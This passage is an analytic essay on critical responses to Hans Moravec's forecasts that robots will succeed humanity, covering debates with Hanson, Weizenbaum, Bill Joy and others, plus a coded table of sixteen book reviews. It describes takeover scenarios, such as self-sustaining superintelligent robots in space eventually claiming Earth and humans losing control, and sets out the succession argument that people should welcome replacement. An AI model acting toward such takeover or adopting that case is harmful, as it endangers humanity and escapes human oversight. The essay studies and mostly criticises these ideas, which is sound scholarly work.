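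Moravec answered with a model that starts with 1,000 researchers, each with a computer that costs $100,000 a year and runs at 100 MIPS. In the model, the price of computing power halves every year, and a humanlike mind needs 100 million MIPS.

| Researchers kept | Computer budget for each, per year | Year in which the hardware is fast enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 20 |
| 500 | $200,000 | 19 |
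| 125 | $800,000 | 17 |
| 10 | $10 million | 14 |

Dismissing 99 per cent of the field would make the hardware available only six years sooner, and Moravec did not think ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in fourteen years. He wrote that much depends on luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". This is a sensible answer, but in giving it Moravec conceded that progress also depends on how many things people try. Hanson replied that the model needed to include the number of trials required and the cost of each. Otherwise, the best plan might be to stop all research and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

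His other, more damaging objection concerned Moravec's evidence, which came from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Hanson wrote that many researchers had long avoided these fields because they expected slow computers to hold them back, and had instead chosen problems where they thought the obstacle was how much a program knew. Faster computers helped in the fields where researchers had expected them to help, which is little evidence that they would help in the others.

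Moravec replied that most human intuition is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second "as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson asked whether his rule might then fail for acquiring that knowledge. Moravec did not answer directly, but said that computer power was the pacing factor "under current circumstances" and that he hoped a large robot industry would do the experiments and gather the data. Language models later acquired much of this knowledge from text using very fast computers, so speed mattered in Hanson's fields too. But they also needed existing writing, which better chips could not have supplied.

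Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, criticized Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. He thought the retina was a poor sample because it is flat, highly optimized tissue, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. Since the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, he concluded that Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS might be ten to a hundred times too low. But multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by those numbers gives 1 to 10 million MIPS, which would make Moravec's figure too high, not too low.

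Sandberg's other calculation does support him. He divided the cortex into about 100 million columns of cells, each connected to 1 per cent of the others, for a total of 100 trillion links. If each link carries 100 signals a second and each signal takes one instruction to handle, the brain needs 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec answered that counting signals measures the "fuss" in a computation instead of its result. That reply works better for building a robot than for faithfully copying a patient's mind, and later estimates for copying were higher. Grace (2015) reports that in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a brain's spiking neurons would take 10^18 operations a second, ten thousand times Moravec's figure.

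Włodzisław Duch, who worked on computational intelligence in Poland, was surprised at so much emphasis on speed. He wrote that Japan's Fifth Generation project had also advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make each second, and that not much had come of it. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, thought Moravec was too cautious. He thought the hardware for a humanlike mind was already available, because he guessed that less than $6,000 worth of reprogrammable chips would give a desktop computer the power of Deep Blue. By Moravec's figures, such a computer would have had about a thirtieth of the power of a brain.

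David Villa also wanted to go faster. If $20 million would buy a machine close to human intelligence, he wrote, $30 or $40 million might buy one beyond it, and the process could then "bootstrap" its way to cheap and powerful super-minds. Moravec objected that the price would be at least hundreds of millions. Neither asked whether a mind that improved itself this way would be safe.

### Turtles on the beach

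Some Extropians liked passages that might have worried them. Hanson (2000), in *Re: Moravec article available*, picked out a section of "Harvard Doesn't Publish Science Fiction" in which Moravec wrote that competitors and predators would force even immortals to change in ways they had not chosen. Moravec thought it therefore ultimately made no difference whether machines carried on alone or with copies of people among them. On this view, being absorbed by a stronger mind only speeds up what would eventually happen to everyone, which may be why readers who shared it were not alarmed.

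List member Jim Fehlinger did find the predators frightening. In January 2001 he recalled reading in *Robot* that the first Exes would "rule the roost", picking off newcomers as they left Earth and perhaps eventually holding the planet hostage. Samantha Atkins asked where Moravec had written this. Sandberg said Fehlinger's account was extremely different from the book he had read, which described a fast-evolving ecology or market where latecomers might have to make painful adaptations. He thought part of the account came from Moravec's older essay "Pigs in Cyberspace". If so, Moravec probably had the predators in mind well before Easton added them to his review.

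Fehlinger had lent out his copy, so he bought another and quoted it as evidence in *Re: Disquieting transhumanism*. Moravec compares people who flee the solar system in fast starships to newly hatched turtles scrambling to the sea "under greedy swooping birds". He compares others, who negotiate to be absorbed on good terms, to Faust taking bids for his soul from competing devils. He also writes that comfortable life on Earth "cannot last forever", because sooner or later something among the Exes "will come back to bite".

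Samantha Atkins replied that none of this showed Exes lurking in orbit to destroy newcomers. She saw only a logical extrapolation of possible niches, not very different from many periods of human history when people often lost everything they owned, "although we usually stop short of killing the person". She was right that it didn't show an ambush, but killing the person is a large difference. Fehlinger's last quotation is also more troubling than an ambush, because it concerns the people who stay behind. Easton could assume that the danger was far away in space, and the reviewers who looked forward to a long retirement assumed it would be safe, but Moravec expected the danger to reach Earth.

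Extropians had discussed dangerous minds before, without reference to *Robot*. In December 1998, Yudkowsky (1998), then planning how to build a superintelligence, argued that if something is objectively moral, beings far more intelligent than people will reliably see that and act on it. Bostrom was "not at all certain" of this, since some very intelligent people are also very wicked. In a later message, Bostrom (1998) defended building in a moral system with chosen values, an approach Yudkowsky had called exactly the wrong answer. Another member wrote in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* that he would rather have no Singularity than live "at the mercy of posthuman Gods". Moravec planned built-in laws for the companies that served people on Earth, but his ex-humans would be "free of any mandatory laws" from the start, so anyone who shared Bostrom's doubt had reason to worry about them.

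## Objections to replacement itself, and warnings of danger

In a sentence from *Robot* that Tom Easton quotes, Moravec writes that among many nice reviews of *Mind Children* "an angry few brandished words like 'horrific,' 'nightmare' and 'immoral'". Moravec adds that at least one review was "too irate to publish".

Only "horrific" can be traced to a known review. Penrose used it twice in the *New York Review of Books*, both times about the robot surgeon's operation, but he hardly sounds angry, and his review also recommends the book. Hayles called Moravec's dream a "nightmare", but he cannot have been referring to her, because her book came out in 1999 and Easton's earlier review shows that the sentence was already in *Mind Age*, the manuscript Bantam had planned to publish in 1994. No known review calls *Mind Children* immoral, and the irate review has not been found.

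In *Superhumanism*, his 1995 *Wired* profile of Moravec, Platt quotes the reviewer Poovan Murugesan, who called Moravec "a loose cannon of fast ideas" and accused him of "irresponsible optimism". Platt also reports that Joseph Weizenbaum, a retired professor of computer science at MIT, considered *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

### Weizenbaum and the image of man

Weizenbaum was born to Jewish parents in 1923 and fled Nazi Germany in 1936. He became famous for ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and later for his attacks on artificial intelligence research. Platt only paraphrases the comparison with Hitler's book, but Weizenbaum defended a similar one in an interview published in German in 2000. In *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, the interviewer, Pörksen, reminded him that he had accused Moravec of aiming at a "final solution to the question of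 humanity". Pörksen said he did not see the point of the analogy.

Weizenbaum replied that Moravec obviously did not practise the Hitler salute in front of a mirror every morning. But he thought Moravec shared the Nazis' degraded idea of human beings and their fantasy of a perfect new man.

Weizenbaum did not expect Moravec's robots for many generations, if ever, and thought that arguing about whether they were feasible was "a losing game". He feared what the idea could do in the meantime. The Nazis called Jews vermin, which made it easier for people to murder them, and Weizenbaum thought that calling a human being nothing more than an information-processing machine takes away respect in the same way. He concluded that people who accept the description will find cruelty easier and even the end of humanity bearable.

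The comparison is unfair to Moravec in one important way. The Nazis denied that their victims were fully human, whereas Moravec wanted to count more things as persons. Someone who thinks a robot could be his child has no reason to respect his neighbour less for being a kind of machine. One can also believe that people consist only of atoms and still think murder is terrible. But Weizenbaum was right that Moravec was trying to make the end of humanity bearable, which is why Moravec told people that the robots were their progeny. He could also disdain the living, and Platt found the phrase "Earth's small-minded biological natives" in the book Moravec was then trying to publish.

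Pörksen objected that people have long compared themselves to machines, as when they call the heart a pump. Weizenbaum accepted such comparisons, which he thought scientists needed, but he objected to adding the words "nothing more than". Moravec came close to using those words when he called everything about a person except the pattern "mere jelly".

### Leaving the body

Weizenbaum also said that Moravec "despises the body". The critic Mark Dery made a similar complaint in *Escape Velocity* (1996), a book about people who hoped that computers would free them from their bodies. According to RealTime's review, *Countering cyber desire*, Dery attacked the "technocratic elitism" of Moravec's ideas on robotics and considered fantasies of downloading the brain dangerously distorted.

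Dery expresses his own doubt about downloading in a passage that Rheingold quotes in *Escape Velocity*, a web page about the book. Dery imagines that tiny machines have taken a person's brain apart and encoded it in a computer, and that the person wakes to find that "an ineffable something had gotten lost in translation". He compares this person to a character in Pat Cadigan's novel *Synners* who drifts through cyberspace, unable to remember what having a body feels like, and wants to scream but has "nothing to scream with".

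In a reply on Rheingold's site, Dery admitted that he felt the attraction too and asked who had not dreamed of "disembodied barrel rolls" through cyberspace. But he could not forget *The Silicon Man*, Charles Platt's novel about a man who is downloaded against his will and realizes he will never again hold his wife and child in arms of flesh. Platt also profiled Moravec and later celebrated *Robot* in *Wired*.

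Much of what people care about, such as holding a child, requires a body. The argument is that anyone who treats the body as a mere container will overlook the loss of these things when judging the transfer, so Moravec's future is worse than he makes it look.

Moravec could answer that his patient gets a new body, and that a good enough body could hold a child. In his essay "Pigs in Cyberspace" he conceded that a transferred mind would need at least the illusion of a body to stay sane. If so, Dery's doubt is about the quality of the copy, which better engineering might improve. The man in Platt's novel also suffers because he never agreed to the transfer and his family is still outside. A volunteer who went with his family would have neither complaint.

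The objection is stronger against what Moravec expected to happen later. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) predicted that competitors in space would succeed by using matter "in ever more refined and useful forms". A mind that devoted resources to a humanlike body would lose to one that didn't, so even someone who loved having a body might have to give it up.

### A religious hope

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble placed Moravec in a much longer Western history in which, he argued, technology and Christianity grew up together. The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code* quotes his claim, which he meant literally, that technology "has been and remains suffused with religious belief". His chapter on artificial intelligence, "The Immortal Mind", describes Moravec, Alan Turing and Marvin Minsky as among the researchers who saw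 a godlike intelligence without a body as a step towards living forever.

Noble thought the urge to advance came from beliefs that the apocalypse was near and that knowledge could restore what people lost in Eden. According to Penguin Random House's description of his book *The Religion of Technology*, he concluded that this partnership of religion and technology had once served human welfare but now threatened human survival. Applied to Moravec, the argument is roughly that his hope of leaving the body came from religion rather than from evidence about machines, and that society should not let such hopes direct its research because people who put their hope in another world neglect this one.

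Moravec would have conceded much of the resemblance. He told Platt he was raised Catholic and rebelled as a teenager. By 1995 he was "a little less hard-core" in his atheism and thought his ideas about resurrection were in some ways close to those of early theologians. His patient's new body, in any style and material, is much like the glorified body that Christians expect in heaven.

But a hope can have a religious origin and still be well founded. Johannes Kepler was looking for God's geometrical plan when he worked out the orbits of the planets. Noble's history is more useful for finding where Moravec might have accepted weak evidence because he liked the conclusion. The obvious candidate is his plan to revive the dead by calculating the past, which Penrose thought no computer could do.

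The religious comparison also fails on personal survival. Christians hope that each person will be saved, but Moravec's transferred minds merge their memories until little of any individual is left, so a researcher who wanted personal immortality would have reason to be disappointed.

### The people left behind

In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, a founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, asked who accepts responsibility for "those (most of us, after all) who are left behind" if people need to leave Earth to survive. Walker had put the same worry more bluntly in the New York Press, summing up the rules for people who refused to follow Moravec as "evolve or die".

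These critics complain that Moravec offers a long future only to people who become machines, which they say most people will not want, or will not get the chance, to do. They conclude that he must be indifferent to what happens to everyone else, because he has no lasting plan for them.

Platt asked Moravec about the rights of people who do not love progress. "They'll get used to it!" Moravec said, adding that they should enjoy it because everyone would be so rich. He said robots would come through the market and nobody would have to buy one. People would choose a housecleaning robot, then perhaps one that learned, then one that talked and seemed to understand them. But he also compared researchers like himself to "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder", and said that progress is "inflicted on people" just as evolution is.

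Each household could choose not to buy a robot, but that would not bring back a job a robot had taken or stop robots in space from coming to Earth. In a scenario Moravec described to Platt, a company goes out of business and leaves behind an unsupervised research division staffed by robots in the asteroid belt. The result is "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife", which improves quickly and eventually wants the Earth. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," Moravec said. He expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

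Moravec worked out pensions, police clauses and a peaceful Earth in too much detail to be called "indifferent." But those arrangements were temporary, and after them he offered people a painless end and the hope that machines would find their history interesting, which is little comfort to a healthy person who wants to go on living. When Platt called this outcome humanity's demise, Moravec replied, "But I don't consider it a demise," and said that the robots would be humanity's continuation, as children are.

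### Children and parents

Moravec's answer to all these critics depends on the comparison with a family. It can be written as an argument with two premises:

1. Good parents are glad when their children surpass them and take their place.
2. Intelligent robots will be humanity's children.
3. Therefore people should be glad when robots surpass them and take their place.

Children do not normally end their parents' kind. Parents die whether or not they have children, and the human race goes on with the grandchildren, but Moravec's future has a last human generation. When he said that robots would no more mean human extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults, he treated the end of a generation as if it were the end of a species. A dying mother may be consoled that people like her will still fall in love, bury their friends and raise children, but she would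 lose that consolation if robots replaced humanity.

Moravec could reply that a kind should include every mind that human culture has shaped, whatever its body is made of. Adoption gives him some support, since an adopted child has none of its parents' genes and is still completely their child. But adoptive parents and a baby have much in common from the start. The baby already gets hungry and tired, fears being alone and grows attached to whoever looks after it. A robot would have only what its designers built in or what it learned later. Weizenbaum argued that a robot could never be a human being, however human it looked, because it would have a different history. His argument holds for a robot built in a factory, but not obviously for someone who grew up as a human and moved into a machine at eighty.

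The robots' resemblance to humans would also fade. According to Platt, Moravec expected robots to keep many human priorities because they would develop from human programming as a child develops from its parents' DNA. On Earth, designers could check that they did. In space, robots would compete, and those that used energy on affection for people would be at a disadvantage against those that felt none. After enough competition, the robots that inherited the Earth might be only as closely related to humanity as people are to Walker's amoeba, which few people think of as a parent.

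Moravec also expected robots to serve humans for decades before inheriting the planet. He told Platt that they would be "in our thrall" at first, and that the talking household robot would care about its owner's interests "because that's how it's programmed". Designing robots to serve should trouble anyone who thinks of them as children, while someone who thinks of them as appliances has no reason to give up the planet to them. Moravec needed both views, because the robots' service would make humanity's long retirement safe, and seeing them as children would make people welcome its end.

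Weizenbaum suggested that Moravec compared robots to children because the men who dominated the field envied women's ability to give birth, which he called "uterine envy". This is only a guess about motives, and the argument would be no better or worse if a woman had made it. It is more useful to ask who the parents are. A few thousand engineers might take a parent's pride in the robots, but everyone else would have less reason to accept them as heirs.

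Moravec also welcomed the robots for other reasons. He told Platt that a large meteor, an incurable disease or an unstable sun could destroy life on Earth, and that people could survive such disasters by changing themselves in the most fundamental way. This is a good reason for people to live in more than one place, but it is a reason to be replaced only for someone who already accepts that the robots are people. He also asked whether anyone wanted "more millennia of the same old human soap opera", and promised far more interesting stories. He may have been right about the stories, but having new ones does not require replacing humans.

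### Joy turns the premises around

Joy's essay appeared in *Wired* in April 2000. He was himself a computer engineer who had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, designed microprocessors and worked on the ideas that became the Java programming language.

Joy's unease began in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, where he heard Kurzweil predict that people would fuse with robots and Searle object that robots could not be conscious. Kurzweil gave him part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. A passage in it disturbed Joy, who then discovered that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written the passage. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and badly injured Joy's friend David Gelernter.

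Kaczynski had argued that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decided better, so machines would not need to seize power. Eventually, he argued, society would be too complicated for humans to run, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". Joy called Kaczynski criminally insane but could not dismiss the argument. At about the same time, Joy read *Robot* and found it "surprisingly supportive" of Kaczynski's argument.

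He quoted a passage in which Moravec says that species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors. Moravec's example is South America, whose marsupials included equivalents of rats, deer and tigers. When the isthmus of Panama joined the continents, placental mammals from the north displaced nearly all of them within a few thousand years. In a completely free market, Moravec writes, robots would do the same to people without having to attack anyone. Robot companies would bid against one another for matter, energy and space until human beings could no longer afford to live. Governments could prevent this by taxing the companies, "perhaps for a long while".

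Joy called this "a textbook dystopia". Moravec had used the danger to explain why people would need laws and taxes during their retirement. Joy agreed about the danger but doubted that people could design protections against it. The table shows who supplied each step of the argument.

| Step in the argument | Supplied by |
|---|---|
| Species rarely survive superior competitors | Moravec |
| Robots will be superior competitors | Moravec |
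| Only taxes, laws and programming will hold the robots back | Moravec |
| People overestimate their ability to design such systems | Joy |
| Machines that copy themselves will multiply any mistake | Joy |
| So people risk a catastrophe that nobody chose | Joy |

Joy's doubts about design came from his own work. He wrote that he had spent twenty years trying to make computers reliable and that they were "not nearly there yet". Moravec had conceded much of this in 1995. When Platt said that a second set of rules to catch robots that broke the first set seemed unstable, Moravec replied, "It is unstable." Moravec concluded that writing the rules would be the most important thing humanity ever did and would attract the best minds of the century, while Joy concluded that people should not put themselves in a position where everything depended on those rules.

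Joy proposed "relinquishment", meaning limits on research into the most dangerous technologies. His precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. He admitted that robots would be harder to control, because companies would build them for ordinary customers. Like Kuipers, he thought people could know how to build something and still decide not to, a possibility that Moravec's talk of boulders ruled out.

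Joy also raised objections that did not depend on an accident. He doubted that downloaded people would be "ourselves or even human" and wrote that the robots "would in no sense be our children". He offered this as an impression, with little argument, but it contradicts the premise of Moravec's whole case for being glad about replacement.

The South American example is less clear-cut than either man supposed. More than a hundred species of opossum, which are marsupials, still live in Central and South America, and one has spread as far north as Canada. Opossums survived partly because they eat almost anything and need little space. A species can live beside stronger competitors if they leave it enough resources. But on Moravec's account, robots would find a use for all the matter and energy they could reach, which might leave people nothing to live on.

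The economic version also has a gap, because people who own land become rich when robot companies bid up its price. The people in danger are those who own nothing the robots want, and anyone whose property rights the robots can ignore. Moravec's taxes would help those without property, but taxes and property rights both depend on robots obeying the law, so Joy's doubt still applies.

Joy was less critical of Moravec's dates. He expected that by 2030 machines would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, "sufficient to implement the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec", and so made the inference from hardware to minds that Holt and Lanier had rejected. He also wrote that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine, because software was so fragile. A program can be very capable and still unreliable, and Joy feared that combination, though fragile software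 could also be a reason to expect no intelligent robots at all.

### Replies to Joy

Raj Reddy doubted that society would pay for such robots, an objection that applied to Joy's fears as much as to Moravec's hopes. *The Invisible Future* answers the charge that people who warn about technology are Luddites by noting that Joy was clearly not one, and neither were Einstein and Oppenheimer, physicists who had warned about nuclear technology. This is a fair defence of Joy's standing to speak, but it doesn't address whether Moravec's forecast was right.

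*Why the future needs Bill Joy*, a reply by someone who had worked in artificial intelligence, addresses Moravec's claims more directly. It argues that predicting new engineering is relatively safe but predicting new science is impossible, and that nobody can say when we will understand intelligence because that would be new science. If this is right, Joy had no more reason than Moravec to trust a date of 2030 or 2040.

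The same author treats copying people differently, arguing that making an atom-for-atom duplicate of a person is an engineering problem and that the duplicate would be as human as a clone or a baby conceived in a laboratory dish. This answers Joy's fear that copied people would not be human, but only for copies made of flesh. Joy was asking about programs, which is what Moravec's patient becomes. The reply also does not settle whether the duplicate would be the same person or another human being.

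Moravec's schedule for robots also assumed that engineers could build intelligence without the new science, by imitating evolution step by step. Researchers have since built capable language models without agreeing on a theory of how intelligence works, so the lack of a theory was less of an obstacle than it seemed. It still matters to Joy's warning, because people have more trouble predicting what a machine will do when they do not understand how it works.

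### The argument returns

Moravec's case for succession has found new supporters among people who build AI. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, a way of training machines by reward, quoted Moravec in his 2023 talk "AI Succession". In September 2025 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that people could choose to regard intelligent machines as their offspring and be proud of them, or decide that the machines are not like us and be horrified. Moravec had presented the family relationship as a fact, but if it is a choice, people who reject it are not making a mistake.

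Opponents have changed more than supporters. Weizenbaum refused to discuss whether the machines were feasible, and Penrose thought computers would never understand anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 1998 expected a superintelligence to recognize what is moral and act on it, now expects it to kill everyone. He and Nate Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers cannot reliably control what such a machine will want. This objection also counts against Moravec's comparison of the machines to children, since parents can usually expect a child to have recognizably human wants.

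Language models are one new piece of evidence for Moravec's side, because they learned from vast amounts of human writing and so inherited human culture more directly than the household robots he imagined. It is much harder to establish whether they also inherited any concern for human beings, since a model trained on millions of letters to mothers can write an affectionate one without feeling affection.

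People debating the subject today sometimes ask for a choice between a future where humans survive without artificial intelligence and one where artificial intelligence replaces humans and spreads across the galaxy. Moravec avoided that choice by counting the machines as human.

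## How often each objection was made

Sixteen reviews of Moravec's books (six of *Mind Children* and ten of *Robot*) are complete enough to compare line by line. Nine contain none of the five kinds of objection. The most common objection, made by four reviewers, was that succession is undesirable. Two reviewers warned of danger.

Two of the sixteen, those by Penrose and Walker, raised danger. That proportion, one in eight, is close to the one in seven among those by McCarthy, Perrin, Leithauser, Penrose, Holt, Easton and Case, where only Penrose raised it.

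### What counts as an objection

The five kinds are the ones defined at the start, and these rules settle most of the doubtful cases:

1. The reviewer must make the objection. Repeating an alarming prediction of Moravec's does not count, and neither does reporting that other people find it terrifying.
2. One sentence is enough, but it must say what is wrong. Holt wrote that part of *Robot* "sometimes made my flesh creep" without giving a reason, so that remark does not count.
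3. A complaint that Moravec skipped a question counts only if the reviewer gives some reason to doubt his answer. Waldrop wanted an argument about consciousness but agreed with Moravec's view of it, which is a no for feasibility. He also named things that people might lose, such as purpose and dignity, which is a yes for desirability.
4. In a review of several books, only objections to Moravec count. Killheffer doubted that brain research would keep up with Kurzweil's timetable and asked who could afford to be uploaded, but he found Moravec's robots technically believable.
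5. A doubt that could concern either possibility or dates counts as a timeline objection, which is the weaker claim.
6. The verdict is on the book and not on the future it describes. A reviewer can recommend a book whose predictions appal him.

### Perrin, Leithauser and Case

Perrin is counted as making none of the five objections. He wrote that robots "will take over first Earth and then the universe", but as part of a numbered list of Moravec's beliefs, not as a warning. In the rest of the piece he describes Japanese factories, complains about the prose and advises sceptics, without expressing any fear.

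Leithauser faulted Moravec for neglecting the "darker psychological and moral implications" of his vision, and thought that people who became immortal might no longer be human. The loss he described would be just as great if every transfer succeeded and no robot ever misbehaved, so he is marked yes for desirability and no for danger.

Case is harder to classify. He expected most labourers to become unemployable "at any wage", an outcome nobody would have chosen, because each company would only have decided to buy some robots. The definition of danger as harm that nobody chose could include this if read literally. But the robots in his account do exactly what their owners want. The harm comes from the effect on wages when many owners buy them, and a government could relieve it with pensions without interfering with the machines. The main count therefore doesn't include him among those who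 raised the danger objection.

Penrose has a yes for five objections, but the evidence for one of them, desirability, is thin. On survival, he argued that the patient's awareness would end during the robot surgeon's operation, whatever the computer could do afterwards. He also rejected the idea that a computer could take over someone's identity by collecting information about them. On desirability, he only expressed horror at an operation that Moravec found attractive and dismay at a world ruled by "insentient robots". The evidence on danger is much stronger, because he warned of evolving programs over which "all human control is ultimately to be lost".

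### The sixteen reviews

| Review | Date | Venue | Writer's occupation | Verdict | Feasibility | Timeline | Survival | Desirability | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***Mind Children*** | | | | | | | | | |
| McCarthy | Dec 1986 | Report to Harvard University Press | Computer scientist | Favourable | No | No | No | No | No |
| Kirkus Reviews (1988) | 15 Sept 1988 | Kirkus Reviews | Unnamed trade reviewer | Favourable | No | No | No | No | No |
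| Perrin | 23 Oct 1988 | Washington Post | College teacher | Mixed | No | No | No | No | No |
| Waldrop | 1 Jan 1989 | New York Times | Science reporter | Mixed | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Leithauser | 9 Jan 1989 | New Yorker | Poet and novelist | Favourable | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Penrose | 1 Feb 1990 | New York Review of Books | Mathematical physicist | Critical | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
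| ***Robot*** | | | | | | | | | |
| Holt | Autumn 1998 | Lingua Franca | Essayist | Mixed | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Publishers Weekly (1998) | 5 Oct 1998 | Publishers Weekly | Unnamed trade reviewer | Favourable | No | No | No | No | No |
| Kirkus Reviews (1998) | 15 Oct 1998 | Kirkus Reviews | Unnamed trade reviewer | Favourable | No | No | No | No | No |
| Taylor (1998) | 1 Nov 1998 | Booklist | Trade reviewer | Favourable | No | No | No | No | No |
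| Platt | Dec 1998 | Wired | Novelist and journalist | Favourable | No | No | No | No | No |
| Walker | 17 Feb 1999 | New York Press | Newspaper reviewer | Mixed | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Dewdney | 27 Feb 1999 | Globe and Mail | Author | Favourable | No | No | No | No | No |
| Easton | Apr 1999 | Analog | Book columnist | Favourable | No | No | No | No | No |
| Killheffer | Oct/Nov 1999 | Fantasy & Science Fiction | Book columnist | Mixed | No | No | No | Yes | No |
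| Case | 16 May 2000 | SIAM News | Independent consultant | Favourable | No | Yes | No | No | No |

The next table gives the totals. The scientific and technical writers are McCarthy, Penrose and Case, and the science-fiction columnists are Easton and Killheffer.

| Group | Reviews | Feasibility | Timeline | Survival | Desirability | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mind Children* | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
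| *Robot* | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Scientific and technical writers | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Newspaper and magazine writers | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Book-trade reviewers | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Science-fiction columnists | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All reviews | 16 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Danger objections were at least as common as feasibility objections and more common than survival objections. The sixteen reviews contain twelve objections, five of them made by Penrose. The other reviews of *Mind Children* contain two, both about desirability.

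The five columns also leave out some complaints. McCarthy and Penrose both wanted Moravec to separate science from wishful thinking. Holt asked what profit there was in a robot that could do everything a human can, and Killheffer suggested that people might choose not to build one. The last two complaints dispute Moravec's claim that intelligent machines are inevitable, and a reviewer can make them while accepting that the machines are possible, safe and even desirable.

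### If unemployment counts as danger

A looser definition of danger raises the total, though not by much. Each row of this table adds one review to the row above.

| What counts as danger | Review added | *Mind Children* | *Robot* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm or loss of control that nobody chose, apart from unemployment | Penrose and Walker | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Mass unemployment as well | Case | 1 | 2 | 3 |
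| A complaint that Moravec neglected employment as well | Waldrop | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A passing remark about keeping control as well | Killheffer | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The second row includes only reviewers who present unemployment as a harm. Publishers Weekly, Platt and Dewdney also expected robots to do people's work, but they are not counted because they looked forward to the leisure. Case fits only partly, because he thought poor countries would suffer but accepted Moravec's promise of a comfortable retirement for people in rich ones.

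Waldrop's robot soldiers do not count under any of the four definitions, because an army that builds a robot to kill intends the harm. Killheffer remarked in passing on stopping robots from taking charge, but he mainly objected to the gentle replacement of humans that Moravec had planned, and the count already includes that objection under desirability.

### Reviews outside the count

A "no" in the table means that the objection appears nowhere in the review. At least sixteen other pieces would have to be coded from an extract, a quotation or a bare entry in a list, which can show that an objection was made but not that it was absent from the full piece.

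For *Mind Children* they are:

- Easton's earlier review in *Analog*, which Author Wars lists
- Erdt (1989), *Mind Children, the Future of Robot and Human Intelligence*, four pages in the journal *Computers and the Humanities*
- Owen in *Robotica*
- Poovan Murugesan, whom Platt quoted in 1995
- an unnamed reviewer whom the publisher quotes on Fishpond

For *Robot* they are:

- the *Washington Post* of 8 November 1998, the *Houston Chronicle*, *Foresight Update* and *Event Horizon*, all on Moravec's list
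- McGinn in the *New York Times*
- Casti in *Nature*
- The Futurist
- Williams in *Red Herring*
- Chapman in the Los Angeles Times
- Burch, posting to the Extropians
- a joint review in *Slate*, apparently of *Robot* and its two rivals, which Khare (1999), in *Web links for "engineering everywhere"*, mentions

The publisher's quotations show why extracts are a poor basis for counting objections. Anyone who read Waldrop and Leithauser only in the extracts on Fishpond would record two favourable reviews and no objections. An unnamed reviewer quoted there evidently expected complaints, calling the book "an intellectual party that shouldn't be pooped", however much it disturbs the neighbours.

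The pieces left out of the main count contain some clear objections. McGinn and Chapman both relied on Searle's argument against strong AI, and counting them would raise the feasibility total from two to four. McGinn was the only professional philosopher to review either book, so the main count includes no philosophers. Chapman quoted Kuipers's comparison of intelligent machines with a nuclear arsenal, which would raise the danger total to three if quoting a warning counts as making one.

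Joy's essay in *Wired* clearly makes a danger objection, but it is not a review and is not in either list. Weizenbaum's remarks to interviewers and Hayles's book are also missing from both lists.

### Whose reviews survive

Moravec chose to list thirteen of the sixteen reviews counted here on his website. *Book Reviews of ROBOT* lists eighteen reviews, including all ten in the count. *Book Reviews of Mind Children* lists only three, by Perrin, Waldrop and Leithauser, and all three are in the count.

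Moravec left Penrose's review, the most hostile of the sixteen, off his list for *Mind Children*, although he had written Penrose an open letter in the month it appeared. This looks like an attempt to leave out criticism, but he also left out the friendly Kirkus notice of 1988, and his list for *Robot* includes Holt, Walker and McGinn, who all criticized him. He may only have listed what he could easily find online. A reader who relied on his list for *Mind Children* would find two objections instead of seven.

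The count probably misses some hostile reviews. Easton reports that Moravec remembered a few angry reviews of *Mind Children*, but the count includes only one review that is mostly critical.

Fifteen of the sixteen pieces counted were written for American publishers or periodicals, and the other appeared in Canada. *Mind Children* soon came out in five other languages, but the count includes no reviews in those languages. Weizenbaum's fullest attack appeared in German, so Moravec's critics abroad may have been harsher than those counted here.

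The record also over-represents texts that were put on the web, which was much easier to do in 1999 than in 1989. Moravec's eighteen reviews of *Robot* and three of *Mind Children* therefore do not show that *Robot* was six times as widely reviewed.

Two of the sixteen raised danger as an objection. In a random sample of that size, this would be consistent with a true rate of about 2 to 38 per cent. The sixteen are not a random sample, so the uncertainty is even greater.

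### Why so few reviewers warned of danger

Disbelief in the machines could explain why Holt, who had "the gravest doubts" about Moravec's projections, gave no warning of danger, but it explains hardly anyone else's silence. Fourteen of the sixteen reviewers raised no feasibility objection, and thirteen of those fourteen gave no warning. Penrose gave two warnings, although he had the most elaborate reasons for thinking that computers would never understand anything.

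Moravec's manner is a better explanation. Leithauser called his style "reassuringly commonsensical" and thought it made revolutionary ideas seem plausible. Moravec also offered reassurances along with the threats, and reviewers tended to report both. Easton mentioned both predators and robots programmed to be "happy slaves", and Taylor mentioned a Darwinian struggle in space and an Earth kept as a nature refuge. Reviewers who had just read about the safeguards might not have thought to ask whether they would work.

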